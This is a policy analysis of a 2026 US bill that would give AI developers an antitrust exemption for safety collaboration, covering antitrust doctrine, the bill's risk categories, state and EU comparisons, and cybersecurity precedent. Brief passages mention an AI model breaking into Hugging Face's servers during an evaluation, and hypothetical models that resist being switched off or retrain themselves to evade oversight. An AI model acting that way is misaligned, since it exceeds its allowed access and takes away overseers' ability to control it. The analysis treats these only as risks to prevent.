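# Defining which AI safety agreements a statutory antitrust exemption should cover

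## Why agreements between rival AI developers raise antitrust problems

Antitrust law protects competition between businesses. The main US antitrust statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, and its classic target is the cartel, a group of rivals who agree to raise prices or limit supply instead of competing. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are rivals because they sell similar products to the same customers. Some of their leaders also think the technology is dangerous enough to warrant joint action, such as warning each other about attacks, testing each other's models or slowing development together. In July 2026, members of both houses of Congress introduced a bill to create a statutory exemption, under which some of this joint action would not violate the antitrust laws. To define what the exemption covers, a drafter needs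 to know which safety agreements current law already allows and which it probably forbids.

### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court has long read this as covering only unreasonable restraints. Taken literally, it would cover almost any contract, because every contract restrains the people who sign it.

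The section also requires an agreement. A developer that decides on its own to hold a model back does not violate it, even if the delay harms customers. But it can be hard to tell a company's own decision from an agreement. In the "Assist Clause" of its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-minded project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most work) before OpenAI does. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a promise to stop competing might count as one company's own decision, but the other side presumably has to accept the help. Once it does, two competitors may have agreed that one of them will produce less. He doubts that OpenAI will ever carry out the clause, since the charter gives no measurable test for when it applies.

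A horizontal agreement is an agreement between competitors, such as two airlines on the same route agreeing to charge the same baggage fee. An airline's agreement with its caterer is not horizontal. Courts are strictest with horizontal agreements, and they apply the per se rule to some of them, which makes the agreement illegal regardless of its effects or the reasons for it. Two bakeries that fix the price of a loaf lose once the plaintiff proves the agreement, even if the price was fair. The rule covers price-fixing, bid-rigging, the division of customers or territories, and plain output restrictions, in which competitors agree to make, sell or release less than they otherwise would, or to do so later.

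Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing harm to competition against benefits to competition case by case. They now follow steps the Supreme Court set out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show a substantial harm to competition. The defendants can answer with a competitive benefit, such as a better or cheaper product, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have produced the same benefit. Courts would apply this test to two carmakers that pool engineers to develop a better brake.

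Collaborations like that usually come with restrictions. If the carmakers promise not to license the brake to anyone else until the project ends, that promise is an ancillary restraint, a restriction that serves a wider legitimate collaboration and is reasonably necessary to it. Courts judge it under the rule of reason along with the project. If the carmakers also promise each other to launch no new cars for three years, that second promise does nothing to help develop the brake, and a court would see it as an output restriction despite the research project.

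An output restriction can occasionally escape the per se rule. *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) concerned a cap on the number of college football games that universities could sell to television. The Supreme Court called restrictions on price and output "paradigmatic examples of restraints of trade", but it applied the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among its teams. Even under that rule, it struck the cap down. AI developers would find it hard to argue for the rule of reason on the same ground, since each of them can build models without any agreement with the others.

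Lawyers at Holland & Knight, a US firm, similarly expect a court to treat AI laboratories that promise to slow development together very differently from those that invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. If laboratories misjudge what the law allows, the Justice Department can prosecute a cartel as a crime, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can bring their own cases, and private plaintiffs who prove an injury can recover three times their loss.

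### Why a safety motive is a weak defence

Developers who agreed to hold back a model would say they did it to protect the public. The leading case on that defence concerns the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics barred members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. In practice, this ruled out competitive bidding. When the government sued, the society argued that bidding would push engineers to cut corners, and that cheap, careless designs endanger the people who use the buildings.

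In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the defence that competitive bidding for engineering work would endanger the public, without deciding whether it would. Under the rule of reason, the justices held, courts consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the industry, because Congress settled that second question when it passed the Sherman Act. They added that so many products can be dangerous if made badly that an exception for dangerous goods would amount to a repeal of the statute. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Court applied the per se rule to lawyers for poor defendants in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees, although they argued that better pay would mean better representation.

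An AI developer could try to distinguish these cases because both concerned what the members themselves would earn, whereas a laboratory that postpones a model gives up income, at least at first. This difference probably would not save the agreement, because the reasoning in *Professional Engineers* does not depend on greed, and a joint delay also spares each participant the cost of racing the others. A more promising argument is that safety is a competitive benefit, since courts applying the rule of reason can count the gain when joint testing makes a product more reliable. That argument fits a testing programme much better than a promise to release nothing for six months.

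*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article from the Law Reform Institute, a policy group that works on the subject, concludes that public safety justifications "do not fare well" even under the rule of reason. If that is correct, as the 1978 decision gives good reason to think, an agreement whose only benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe needs an Act of Congress to protect it.

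### The agreements a drafter has to sort

Six kinds of agreement come up again and again in the debate, and they sit at very different distances from a cartel.

| Activity | What the rivals would do | Where the competitive risk lies |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Tell each other about attacks, misuse, incidents and flaws in models | The same channel can carry prices, customers or release plans |
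| Joint evaluations | Test each other's models, perhaps before release | Each company learns what the other is about to sell |
| Common capability thresholds | Adopt the same measured level of ability at which precautions begin | Rivals settle together a choice that each would otherwise make alone |
| Deployment delays | Release a finished model later, or to fewer users | Customers wait for a product that already exists |
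| Coordinated pauses | Stop or slow training or development for a time | Better products arrive later, or never |
| Compute limits | Keep the computing power for training or running models under an agreed ceiling | A cap on an essential input works as a cap on output |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation, but only on models that were already public. Felstead thinks this limit may reflect fear of regulators.

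Anthropic first gave its Mythos model, which marked a large step up in hacking ability, only to selected partners, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Each company could do that alone. According to the Law Reform Institute analysis, the problem with acting alone is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. If several American companies have comparable models and only one restricts access, a Chinese laboratory can distill one of the others. An effective restriction would need all of them to agree, and such an agreement starts to look like an output restriction in the antitrust sense.

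The best direct evidence of how much antitrust law holds the companies back is testimony by Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, quoted in Just Security. He said that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to talking about how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. This is an industry body's account of its own members' caution, and the Law Reform Institute writers acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies apart. Still, lawyers' advice can stop an agreement that a judge would have upheld. Felstead argues that most safety collaborations might survive a lawsuit, but that few companies want to be the one to test this.

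### What an exemption adds to agency guidance

The Justice Department and the FTC, which share federal antitrust enforcement, can reassure companies without a new law. They can publish guidelines, issue a policy statement or answer a question about a particular plan, which the Justice Department does through a business review. All of these describe how the agencies intend to use their discretion. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law-firm notes, a court may find them persuasive in a private suit. But they do not stop a competitor, a customer or a state attorney general from suing. Business reviews and advisory opinions also often take months, which is a poor fit for a company that has just found a dangerous flaw.

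Agencies can also withdraw guidance. For more than two decades companies relied on the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* of 2000, which described "safety zones" for joint projects unlikely to harm competition. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew the guidelines, saying they relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, dissented. The guidelines had never addressed AI, but they were the closest thing developers' lawyers had to general advice.

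Congress can go further than the agencies, because an exemption changes the law and so also binds judges and private plaintiffs. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives research partners more limited protection. Courts must judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. The Act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it does not help companies planning a pause.

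The nearest precedent for a full exemption comes from cybersecurity. In April 2014 the agencies announced that they "do not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock" to sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained uneasy, and in December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, under which private entities that exchange such information for cybersecurity purposes do not violate the antitrust laws. The Law Reform Institute writers concede that the Act may not have moved the legal boundary very far, and say its value lay in the certainty it gave. That seems a fair description for threat information, but an exemption for delays and pauses would move the boundary itself.

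Even a full exemption does not prevent a company from being sued. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) ("the 2026 bill"), the exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company that is sued must prove that it acted in good faith and for the purposes the bill protects. The bill's definition of "antitrust laws", taken from the 2015 Act, includes state antitrust law to the extent that it is consistent with federal law. Agency guidance cannot protect a company against a claim under state law.

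### The 2026 bill and the defense bill

The June draft, an earlier version of the bill dated 18 June 2026, is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered it as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sponsors often try to attach smaller measures to the defense bill because Congress has passed one every year for half a century. On 13 July Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, filed a counterpart to the Senate's defense bill. The Congressional Record shows their amendment as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning senators could take it up later. They had no early chance to do so because a vote to begin debate on the whole bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House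 passed its own defense bill on 22 July.

The following day the sponsors introduced the exemption as a separate bill, S. 5105 in the Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House, where Latta had eight co-sponsors from both parties. It covers two kinds of conduct directed at a list of AI security risks: exchanging information or assistance, and agreeing to delay or limit AI development or release after written notice to the Justice Department.

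Under the June draft, companies lost their protection if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that they were not acting in good faith or were otherwise "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Protection would therefore have depended on an agency's opinion, much as it does under guidance. In the 2026 bill, the sponsors removed the FTC's role and made protection depend on what the companies can prove in court. The Attorney General can still obtain an injunction against conduct that breaks the antitrust laws if the companies fail to prove their defence, or if the government shows that their conduct would probably increase the listed risks overall.

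The subject reached a much wider public on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety research could catch up. He also proposed that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on common standards and limits, which might include checkpoints that a model must pass before further development and ceilings on training compute. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging", as Holland & Knight report, and mentioned "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" in a footnote. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed his call the same day.

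Three days later, NDTV Profit reported, citing an unnamed source, that negotiators had included the Schiff–Banks proposal in the defense bill. On 17 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. A provision in an earlier version may not survive, because House and Senate negotiators settle the final text and the White House usually lobbies for changes at that stage.

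The final text of the defense bill was still not public on 4 December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that it could appear within days and that congressional leaders had cleared three measures on chip exports for inclusion. The report does not mention the antitrust exemption, so it is unclear whether the bill contains it. If it does not, little time is left, because bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors would then have to start again in a Congress where Democrats will hold both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

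### Who wants an exemption

The Law Reform Institute writers want a statute and treat agency guidance as a useful first step. They are partly defending their own design, since the institute developed a proposal in 2025 and advised the bill's sponsors. Senator Adam Schiff's office, in its *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), names Google and the advocacy group Encode AI among the supporters. The Justice Department leans towards guidance. Stanley Woodward, head of its Antitrust Division, has suggested that existing law can accommodate safety work and has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Ferguson is "deeply suspicious" of exemption requests, which he regards as an attempt by leading companies to shut out challengers. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division before Woodward, says that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because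 "the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Yet on 7 October Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because people are often talking about different agreements, and the main disagreement is over delays and pauses. Kanter distinguishes sharing threat information from an exemption that could shelter a cartel, and the Law Reform Institute writers accept that some information sharing is presumably legal now.

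## Which AI risks the statute should name

A safety exemption has to define which risks it covers. A drafter can use an open term such as "AI safety" and leave judges to interpret it, write a closed list of risks, or write a list that a government agency may add to.

### Open terms, closed lists and extendable lists

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, separates job losses, biased government decisions and mass surveillance from the security, misuse and control problems often called "catastrophic risk". He includes in the second group cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; models that escape human oversight; and access to models by hostile states. The phrase "AI safety" is broad enough that an exemption for it could cover agreements about all of these subjects.

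The best argument for an open term is that nobody can list in advance the dangers of a technology that changes every few months. With an open term, a company that sees a strange new behaviour in its model can warn its rivals without first deciding which legal category the behaviour belongs to. An early Law Reform Institute draft from May 2025 leaned towards an open term. According to Felstead, who thinks the proposal has "considerable merit", it protected exchanges of information about "a frontier model risk" (frontier models are the most advanced ones). The scope of that protection would depend on how the rest of the statute defined the phrase.

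Companies can give a safety reason for almost any restriction. Felstead imagines two laboratories that agree not to sell their safest models below a minimum price, perhaps so that both can keep paying for safety research. Today that is price-fixing. Under an exemption for "AI safety", the laboratories could argue that the law protects their price floor. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the engineers in 1978, and an open term would let defendants use that defence again.

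An open term would not help cautious companies much either. According to the Law Reform Institute article in Just Security, the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly. A lawyer who cannot predict what a judge will count as "safety" will probably give the same advice as before, especially since courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly.

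With a closed list, companies can check the statute before they act, and Congress decides which dangers justify less competition. The sponsors of the 2026 bill chose this approach. Senator Adam Schiff's office describes the bill as a "targeted affirmative defense" for developers who collaborate exclusively to address a covered risk. Other collaboration stays under ordinary antitrust law.

Closed lists go out of date, however. Twenty months passed between the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity and the 2015 Act. The Law Reform Institute writers, who support the bill's list, expect the next 20 months of AI development to be full of problems that companies cannot handle alone. If one of those problems is missing from the list, joint work on it has no protection until Congress amends the law. Drafters who worry about this tend to write each entry broadly, which brings back some of the vagueness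 of an open term.

An agency could add a new risk much faster than Congress could. But each addition would suspend antitrust law for a new subject, and companies would lobby for additions that suit them. A later administration could reverse the additions, just as the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines. A law giving an agency this power might also face a constitutional challenge. In *Schechter Poultry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down a scheme under which the President approved codes of conduct for whole industries, with an antitrust exemption attached, because Congress had handed over too much of its lawmaking power.

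Letting a modern agency add risks under clear criteria would be easier to defend. Congress could, for example, limit additions to risks that meet a severity standard in the statute, and have each addition lapse after a year unless Congress confirms it. The 2026 bill gives no agency the power to add risks.

### The six risks in the 2026 bill

In the U.S. Senate text, the bill's central term, "covered artificial intelligence security risk", means "the potential for artificial intelligence" to do any of six things, at any stage from development to release. The bill takes its definition of artificial intelligence from the defense act for fiscal year 2019. That definition sets no minimum size or computing power, so the list applies to all AI, although the bill's official description refers to "frontier model risks".

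The first risk on the list is that a covered nation (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) could steal, distill, weaponize, train, develop or deploy AI in a way that poses "a significant threat to the national security". Several American developers who pooled account details, network origins and patterns of use to detect a distillation campaign by the Chinese government would clearly be addressing this risk.

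The same agreement is harder to classify if it targets a private Chinese company, because the category covers only entities that a covered nation owns, controls or directs. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing Kimi K3. If developers acted together against Moonshot, a court might ask them for evidence that the Chinese government was directing the company, and the developers may have none.

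The second category covers AI that could "substantially facilitate" the building or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or of an "offensive cyber weapon". Two developers comparing tests of whether their models give a novice useful help in making a nerve agent would easily fit. An agreement to hold back models that are unusually good at programming would be a borderline case. Such models can help attackers find software flaws, but Anthropic's first partners used Mythos to strengthen their defences, and many customers want programming help unrelated to security. Because the sponsors did not define "offensive cyber weapon", a court would have to decide whether skill at finding flaws is enough.

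The next risk is the failure of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. AI must have the potential to disrupt a system, or to make its operators lose control of it, in a way "reasonably likely" to have a significant impact on security, national public health or safety. Developers who warned each other that their AI agents were sending wrong commands to power stations would qualify. Denise Anderson, chief executive of Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share threat information, says in a press release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026) that the bill would protect "downstream critical infrastructure" as well as AI companies. An agreement about a fault that could close a payment network for a day is a borderline case. Businesses would lose money, but the developers would struggle to show an effect on health or safety, and would have to argue that "security"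 includes economic security.

The fourth category, human control, covers AI that could substantially reduce the ability of developers, users, auditors or government bodies to oversee, contain, restrict access to or switch off that AI. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Developers who exchanged methods for preventing another such break-in would clearly fall within this category.

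An agreement never to publish a model's weights is a much harder case. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model works, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model. On a literal reading, publishing them reduces the developer's ability to restrict access to the model or switch it off. Companies that sell access to closed models could therefore claim protection for a promise not to release open ones, although open models compete with their paid services. An opponent could reply that the category applies only to people with "authority or responsibility" to control the AI, and that a developer gives up this authority when it publishes the weights. The bill's text does not settle which reading is correct.

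Autonomous improvement, the fifth category, means that AI improves its own capabilities or those of other AI. It counts only if it creates "a substantial risk" of one of the four dangers already described. A joint test of whether a model could retrain itself to resist being switched off would qualify. An agreement between developers to limit how much of the code for their next models AI may write is a less clear case, because the improvement may not be autonomous if people still review the code and choose what to build. Rapid progress is not a covered risk in itself, so companies that wanted to slow down would have to connect the pace to a weapon, an infrastructure failure, a hostile state or a loss of control.

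The last category is vulnerability to unauthorized access, which includes copying a model's weights, planting malicious code or manipulated data, and systematically querying a model to distill it. The access must either create a substantial risk of one of the other five dangers or be for a covered nation's benefit or under its direction or control. The exemption would cover developers who warned each other that North Korean agents had planted malicious code in a tool they all use.

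A joint campaign by AI developers against an American start-up that distills their models is a borderline case. The developers decide in their terms of service what use is authorized, so they partly control whether the start-up's conduct falls within the definition. They would still have to show that a cheap copy of their model creates one of the other dangers. They might argue that any copy without safeguards could help someone build a weapon, while the start-up would say they were trying to remove a low-priced rival.

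### What changed between June and July

The June draft of the U.S. House text had the same six categories, but listed the covered-nation risk fifth. In July the sponsors moved it to the top and added the word "distilled". The addition has a limited legal effect because the June draft already treated systematic querying to distill a model as unauthorized access. It matters mainly when a covered nation distills a model without unauthorized access, for example by collecting outputs that other users have published.

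For autonomous improvement, the June draft required only a "reasonable risk" of a listed consequence. The July bill requires a "substantial risk", the phrase both versions use for unauthorized access. Neither phrase comes with a percentage, but "substantial" should make it harder for companies to rely on a remote possibility. The sponsors also widened the category by adding the danger from covered nations to the June list of consequences, which were a weapon, an infrastructure failure or a loss of oversight. Developers could now argue, for example, that China's theft of a model would be more dangerous if the model could improve itself.

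The sponsors also removed "national economic security" from the infrastructure category. The usual federal definition of critical infrastructure, from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, includes systems whose loss would badly damage national economic security. Without the phrase, companies have a weaker claim that the exemption covers agreements to prevent financial disruption. The cut is sensible because companies that fix prices or limit supply have often said they were protecting an industry from economic harm. But "security" is still undefined, so defendants can still argue that it includes economic security. Judges might treat the deletion as evidence against that reading, or might give it little weight because the June text was a proposed amendment to a different bill.

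### Harms the list leaves out

The six categories do not include bias, misinformation, child safety, privacy or job loss. Agreements on those subjects remain subject to ordinary antitrust rules, so whether they are legal depends on what the companies agree to do.

Developers who share a technique for detecting sexual images of children have a good chance under the rule of reason, since they restrict nobody's sales and every participant gets a better product. If they agree not to offer companion chatbots to anyone under 18, they are jointly refusing to supply a group of customers. A judge could treat this as an output restriction, and after *Professional Engineers* their good motive would count for little. An agreement to delay software that automates office work, in order to save jobs, would be even harder to defend because its whole purpose is to keep a useful product off the market.

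Some excluded harms can still be covered under another category. If the Russian government used AI to spread false stories before an election, that could count as a covered nation deploying AI in a way that threatens national security. If an American campaign consultant spread the same stories with the same model, no category would obviously apply. Two companies that share methods for detecting fake videos might therefore be exempt for only part of their project. Privacy raises a similar problem, because the theft of users' conversations is covered if a hostile state is responsible but usually not if ordinary criminals are.

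Supporters may expect the bill to cover more than the risks it lists. In the release from Senator Banks's office, John Connell, Google's head of government affairs, says the bill would help the industry "collaborate on much-needed standard and benchmarks". The bill would protect collaboration on a benchmark that measures how much help a model gives with biological weapons. It would not cover a benchmark for racial bias or factual accuracy, although developers could probably work on one together under existing law.

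Sponsors of other federal AI legislation have drawn a comparable line. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would make rules on testing and auditing models uniform nationally. According to Rebecca Kern of The Capitol Forum, states could still regulate harms involving children, employment and discrimination. Leaving a risk to the states differs from omitting it from the 2026 bill, because state legislators can impose a common rule on every company. When a legislature requires all developers to protect children in the same way, the developers do not need an agreement with each other or an exemption for it.

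Child safety is the strongest candidate for the list, since the harm is serious and few people would dispute the aim. Adding it would carry little risk if the list covered only information sharing, but the bill uses the same list for joint limits on development or release. Adding child safety would therefore also let companies agree to withhold consumer products that children might use, a very large market.

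### Whether the bill sets a minimum severity

A severity floor is the minimum amount of harm that a danger must threaten before companies can rely on the exemption. Several qualifying words in the 2026 bill look like a floor, but most measure something other than the amount of harm.

"Potential for" concerns probability and requires only that the event could happen. In the weapons category, "substantially facilitate" measures how much the AI contributes, so a model that gives expert help with a chemical weapon would meet the test even if the weapon could injure only one person. In the oversight category, "substantially reduce" measures how much control people lose and does not require any harm, so an office scheduling assistant that ignores its off switch could qualify.

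The word "significant" comes closest to setting a minimum severity. It describes the threat to national security in the covered-nation category and the impact of an infrastructure failure. But the sponsors gave no number of deaths, injuries or dollars, so a judge would have to decide years later whether the danger had been significant enough. Unauthorized access for the benefit of a covered nation has no qualifier, so it would include an Iranian government agent using a stolen password to ask a chatbot about the weather.

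These low thresholds suit warnings, because a researcher who has just found a flaw cannot know how many people it might hurt, and having to prove serious danger first would delay the message. They are much less suitable for an agreement to withhold a product from millions of customers. Companies must specify the risk and the scope of the restriction in the notice they send to the Justice Department beforehand, but they do not have to estimate how severe the risk is. The bill's purpose test concerns the companies' motives, not the size of the danger, so an agreement sincerely meant to prevent a small harm could pass it.

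### Definitions with numbers in California and New York

Two states have put numbers in their definitions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law in an online archive, gives the definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

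- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It excludes information already publicly available in similar form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

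New York legislators replaced the 2025 version of their RAISE Act with a text that closely follows California's. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which take effect on 1 January 2027, have the same thresholds, three kinds of conduct and exclusions as California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that made the change, does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage, so an investor panic about AI is not legally a catastrophe, however much shareholders lose.

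Neither state lets an agency add to the list of risks. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of frontier models and of the developers the law covers. The legislature then decides whether to adopt them. In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services can make rules to carry out the Act and recommend changes to the Act in its annual report.

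Congress could not simply copy these definitions into an antitrust exemption. Neither state lists distillation, which is something a rival does to a model and which the sponsors of the 2026 bill particularly want companies to fight. Its harm also builds up gradually, so there may never be a "single incident." A flaw that lets a model escape its developer's control would qualify only if it created a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or very large losses, and a company may not know whether it does when it first wants to warn others.

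Developers also benefit from a short list of catastrophic risks under SB 53, which imposes duties on them, but from a long list under an antitrust exemption, which gives them more freedom. The advocacy group Encode sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and also supports the much broader list in the 2026 bill.

A shared definition would make it hard for a company to claim an exemption because of a catastrophic risk and then deny that risk in its public reports, and California prohibits materially false statements about such risks. But the 2026 bill would keep companies' notices to the Justice Department confidential, so outsiders could not easily compare them with the public reports.

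### The European code's combination of fixed and open risks

The European Union has combined a fixed list of AI risks with an open one. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. In a statement in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting call the code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act.

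Companies that sign must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the areas they have to consider, which include public health, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. Bias and privacy could fall under fundamental rights, although neither is one of the four required risks.

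The open part of Europe's risk list works because a developer that identifies an extra risk takes on more work, and so has little reason to exaggerate. In an antitrust exemption, each extra risk would give the developer another subject on which it could make agreements with its rivals. Harmful manipulation is the one mandatory European risk with no counterpart in the 2026 bill. Under the bill, developers could cooperate to address a model's ability to manipulate people only if they could connect it to another danger, such as a covered nation's influence campaign.

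| Text | Risks it names | Minimum severity | How the list can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 bill | Six categories, including theft by hostile states and autonomous improvement | "Significant" or "substantial" in most categories, with no numbers | Congress must amend it |
| California's SB 53 | Help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, evasion of control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The legislature must amend it |
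| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | The same as California | The legislature must amend it, and a state office can recommend changes |
| EU code | Four risks that signatories must always assess | Developers decide whether the level of risk is acceptable | Developers must look for further systemic risks themselves |

A drafter could use different thresholds for different conduct. The 2026 bill's six categories are workable for exchanges of information, where a low threshold lets people share warnings early. For joint limits on development or release, Congress could also require a foreseeable risk of deaths or damage above a stated number, as California does, but without California's condition that the harm come from a single incident. The companies would then have to estimate that risk, and the Justice Department could ask outside experts to check the estimate. Deaths and damage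 are a poor measure of what a hostile state gains by copying a model, so the covered-nation category would need its own standard. For example, Congress could require a national security agency to find in writing that the model would give that state a serious military or intelligence advantage.

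## Sharing information about threats, incidents and misuse

After naming the risks, a drafter must decide what information about them competitors may share. Two developers worried about a model that helps hackers could warn each other of an attack, but they could also compare launch dates for their next products. Congress made this kind of distinction for cybersecurity in the 2015 Act, and the sponsors of the 2026 bill based their proposal on that law.

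### From the 2014 statement to the 2015 Act

On 10 April 2014, Deputy Attorney General James Cole and FTC Chair Edith Ramirez announced their agencies' joint statement on sharing cybersecurity information, according to the law firm Hunton. The agencies had found that companies hesitated to warn competitors about attacks because their lawyers saw an antitrust risk. According to Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Issue Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information*, the agencies responded that details of a live attack are highly technical and very different from current or future prices and output, and that sharing them cuts costs. For example, a bank that learns which internet address criminals are using against another bank can block that address without learning anything about the other bank's interest rates.

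The reassurance was conditional on companies having safeguards to limit the exchange of competitively sensitive information, according to Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014). The agencies also warned against information sharing "used as a cover to fix prices, allocate markets, or otherwise limit competition", as quoted in the National Law Review.

The statement was only one of the causes of the 2015 Act. The Obama administration had proposed legislation on information sharing as early as 2011. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) pointed out that much of the corporate support for a law came from companies that wanted a safe harbour, which the agencies had not offered. Congress provided that protection and turned the agencies' distinction between technical and commercial information into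 legal definitions.

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) contains the current wording. A "cyber threat indicator" is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of the following:

- suspicious probing of a computer system for weaknesses
- a security vulnerability, or a way of exploiting one or defeating a security control
- a trick that leads a legitimate user to let an attacker in unwittingly
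- an attacker's remote control of a system
- the harm that an incident caused or could cause, including a description of stolen data
- any other attribute of a threat, if no other law forbids its disclosure

A "defensive measure" is a technique, device or procedure that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability, such as a filter for a known virus. The term excludes hacking back, such as using a program that destroys the attacker's computer without the owner's consent. A "cybersecurity purpose" means protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a threat or vulnerability.

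The antitrust clause in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* protects companies that exchange indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. Two hospitals could therefore share the signature of a ransomware program. The clause would not protect information about nurses' wages included in the same message, because it isn't needed to identify ransomware. Before sharing an indicator, the sender must also remove personal information that does not directly relate to the threat.

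### Whether the 2015 Act is still in force

As of early December 2026, the 2015 Act is in force but expires on 11 December. Congress originally gave it ten years and let it lapse on 30 September 2025. Since then, Congress has revived it only through short-term funding laws, most recently in September, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, counts two lapses.

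A long extension of the cyber information-sharing law has support in both parties. But Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He wants an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House put an extension through 2035 into its defense bill, and 35 business associations have asked negotiators to keep it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Some senior lawmakers now fear the defense bill could fail, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). Another stopgap looks more likely than a long extension. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* describes one as apparently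 inevitable, and the White House has suggested it run to 31 March.

The lapses give some evidence of how much an exemption matters. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share intelligence about attacks. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term law, though the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting or expanding. Companies that already trust each other seem to keep sharing information through short gaps in legal protection. AI developers are more like the newcomers, because much of the cooperation they want has not begun.

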